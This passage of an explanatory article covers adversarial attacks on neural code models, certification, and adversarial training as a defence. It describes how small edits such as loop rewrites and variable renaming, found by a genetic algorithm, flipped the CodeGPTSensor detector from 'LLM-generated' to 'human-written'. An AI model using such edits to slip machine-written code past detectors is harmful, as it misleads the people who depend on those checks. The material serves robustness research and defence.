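A sound test also needs at least one strong query-only attack, such as random renaming with many queries or a greedy search that measures the effect of each name. Zero gradients don't affect these attacks. If one of them beats the gradient attack with similar compute, the gradients are misleading, and the gradient attack's failure is weak evidence that the model is robust. The comparison works best when both attacks use the same edits and candidate names.

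Failed attacks can't show that no successful attack exists. That takes a proof covering every allowed edit, called a certificate. Bielik and Vechev note that pruning sometimes leaves so little of the program that a computer can check every valid renaming. For whole networks, Yefet and colleagues knew of guarantees only for continuous inputs such as images, and only for models with at most 88,000 weights, far fewer than code2vec has. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) points to certification methods from text classification, including some that cover word substitutions.

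### Adversarial training since 2025

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that adversarial training through data augmentation is becoming the main defence for large language models of code. Developers add automatically obfuscated malicious programs to the training data. The survey warns that poorly chosen transformations can make the model worse on ordinary code or leave it open to new attacks. Adding examples prepared in advance is also a weaker defence than the min-max procedure, which keeps attacking the model as it trains. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, augmentation with random edits did not make code2seq more robust.

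*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* applies adversarial training to CodeGPTSensor, a detector of LLM-generated code. Changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop, or renaming the loop variable `j` to `n`, switched the detector's classification from "LLM-generated" with 99.99% confidence to "human-written" with at least 99.9% confidence. The researchers found training examples with a genetic algorithm rather than gradients. The algorithm combines renamings with structural edits, and balances fooling the detector, preserving the code's meaning, and keeping the changes small.

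The retrained detector, CodeGPTSensor+, was right 99.2% of the time on unedited Python and 97.0% on unedited Java. On adversarial programs, its accuracy was 272.8% higher than the old detector's in Python and 190.8% higher in Java. These gains are relative, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the old detector was right on at most 27% of the adversarial Python programs and 34% of the Java ones.

The paper describes evaluating both detectors on the same adversarial test set. If the attack built that set to fool the old detector, the result shows that CodeGPTSensor+ resists edits aimed at the old detector. Attacking CodeGPTSensor+ directly would be a harder test.

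Using a larger model does not replace adversarial training. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite programs and kept the 35,498 versions that passed its checks. Four models with 125 million weights were harder to fool than UniXcoder, listed at 223 million, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion. The models also differ in design and pre-training, so size may not be the cause.
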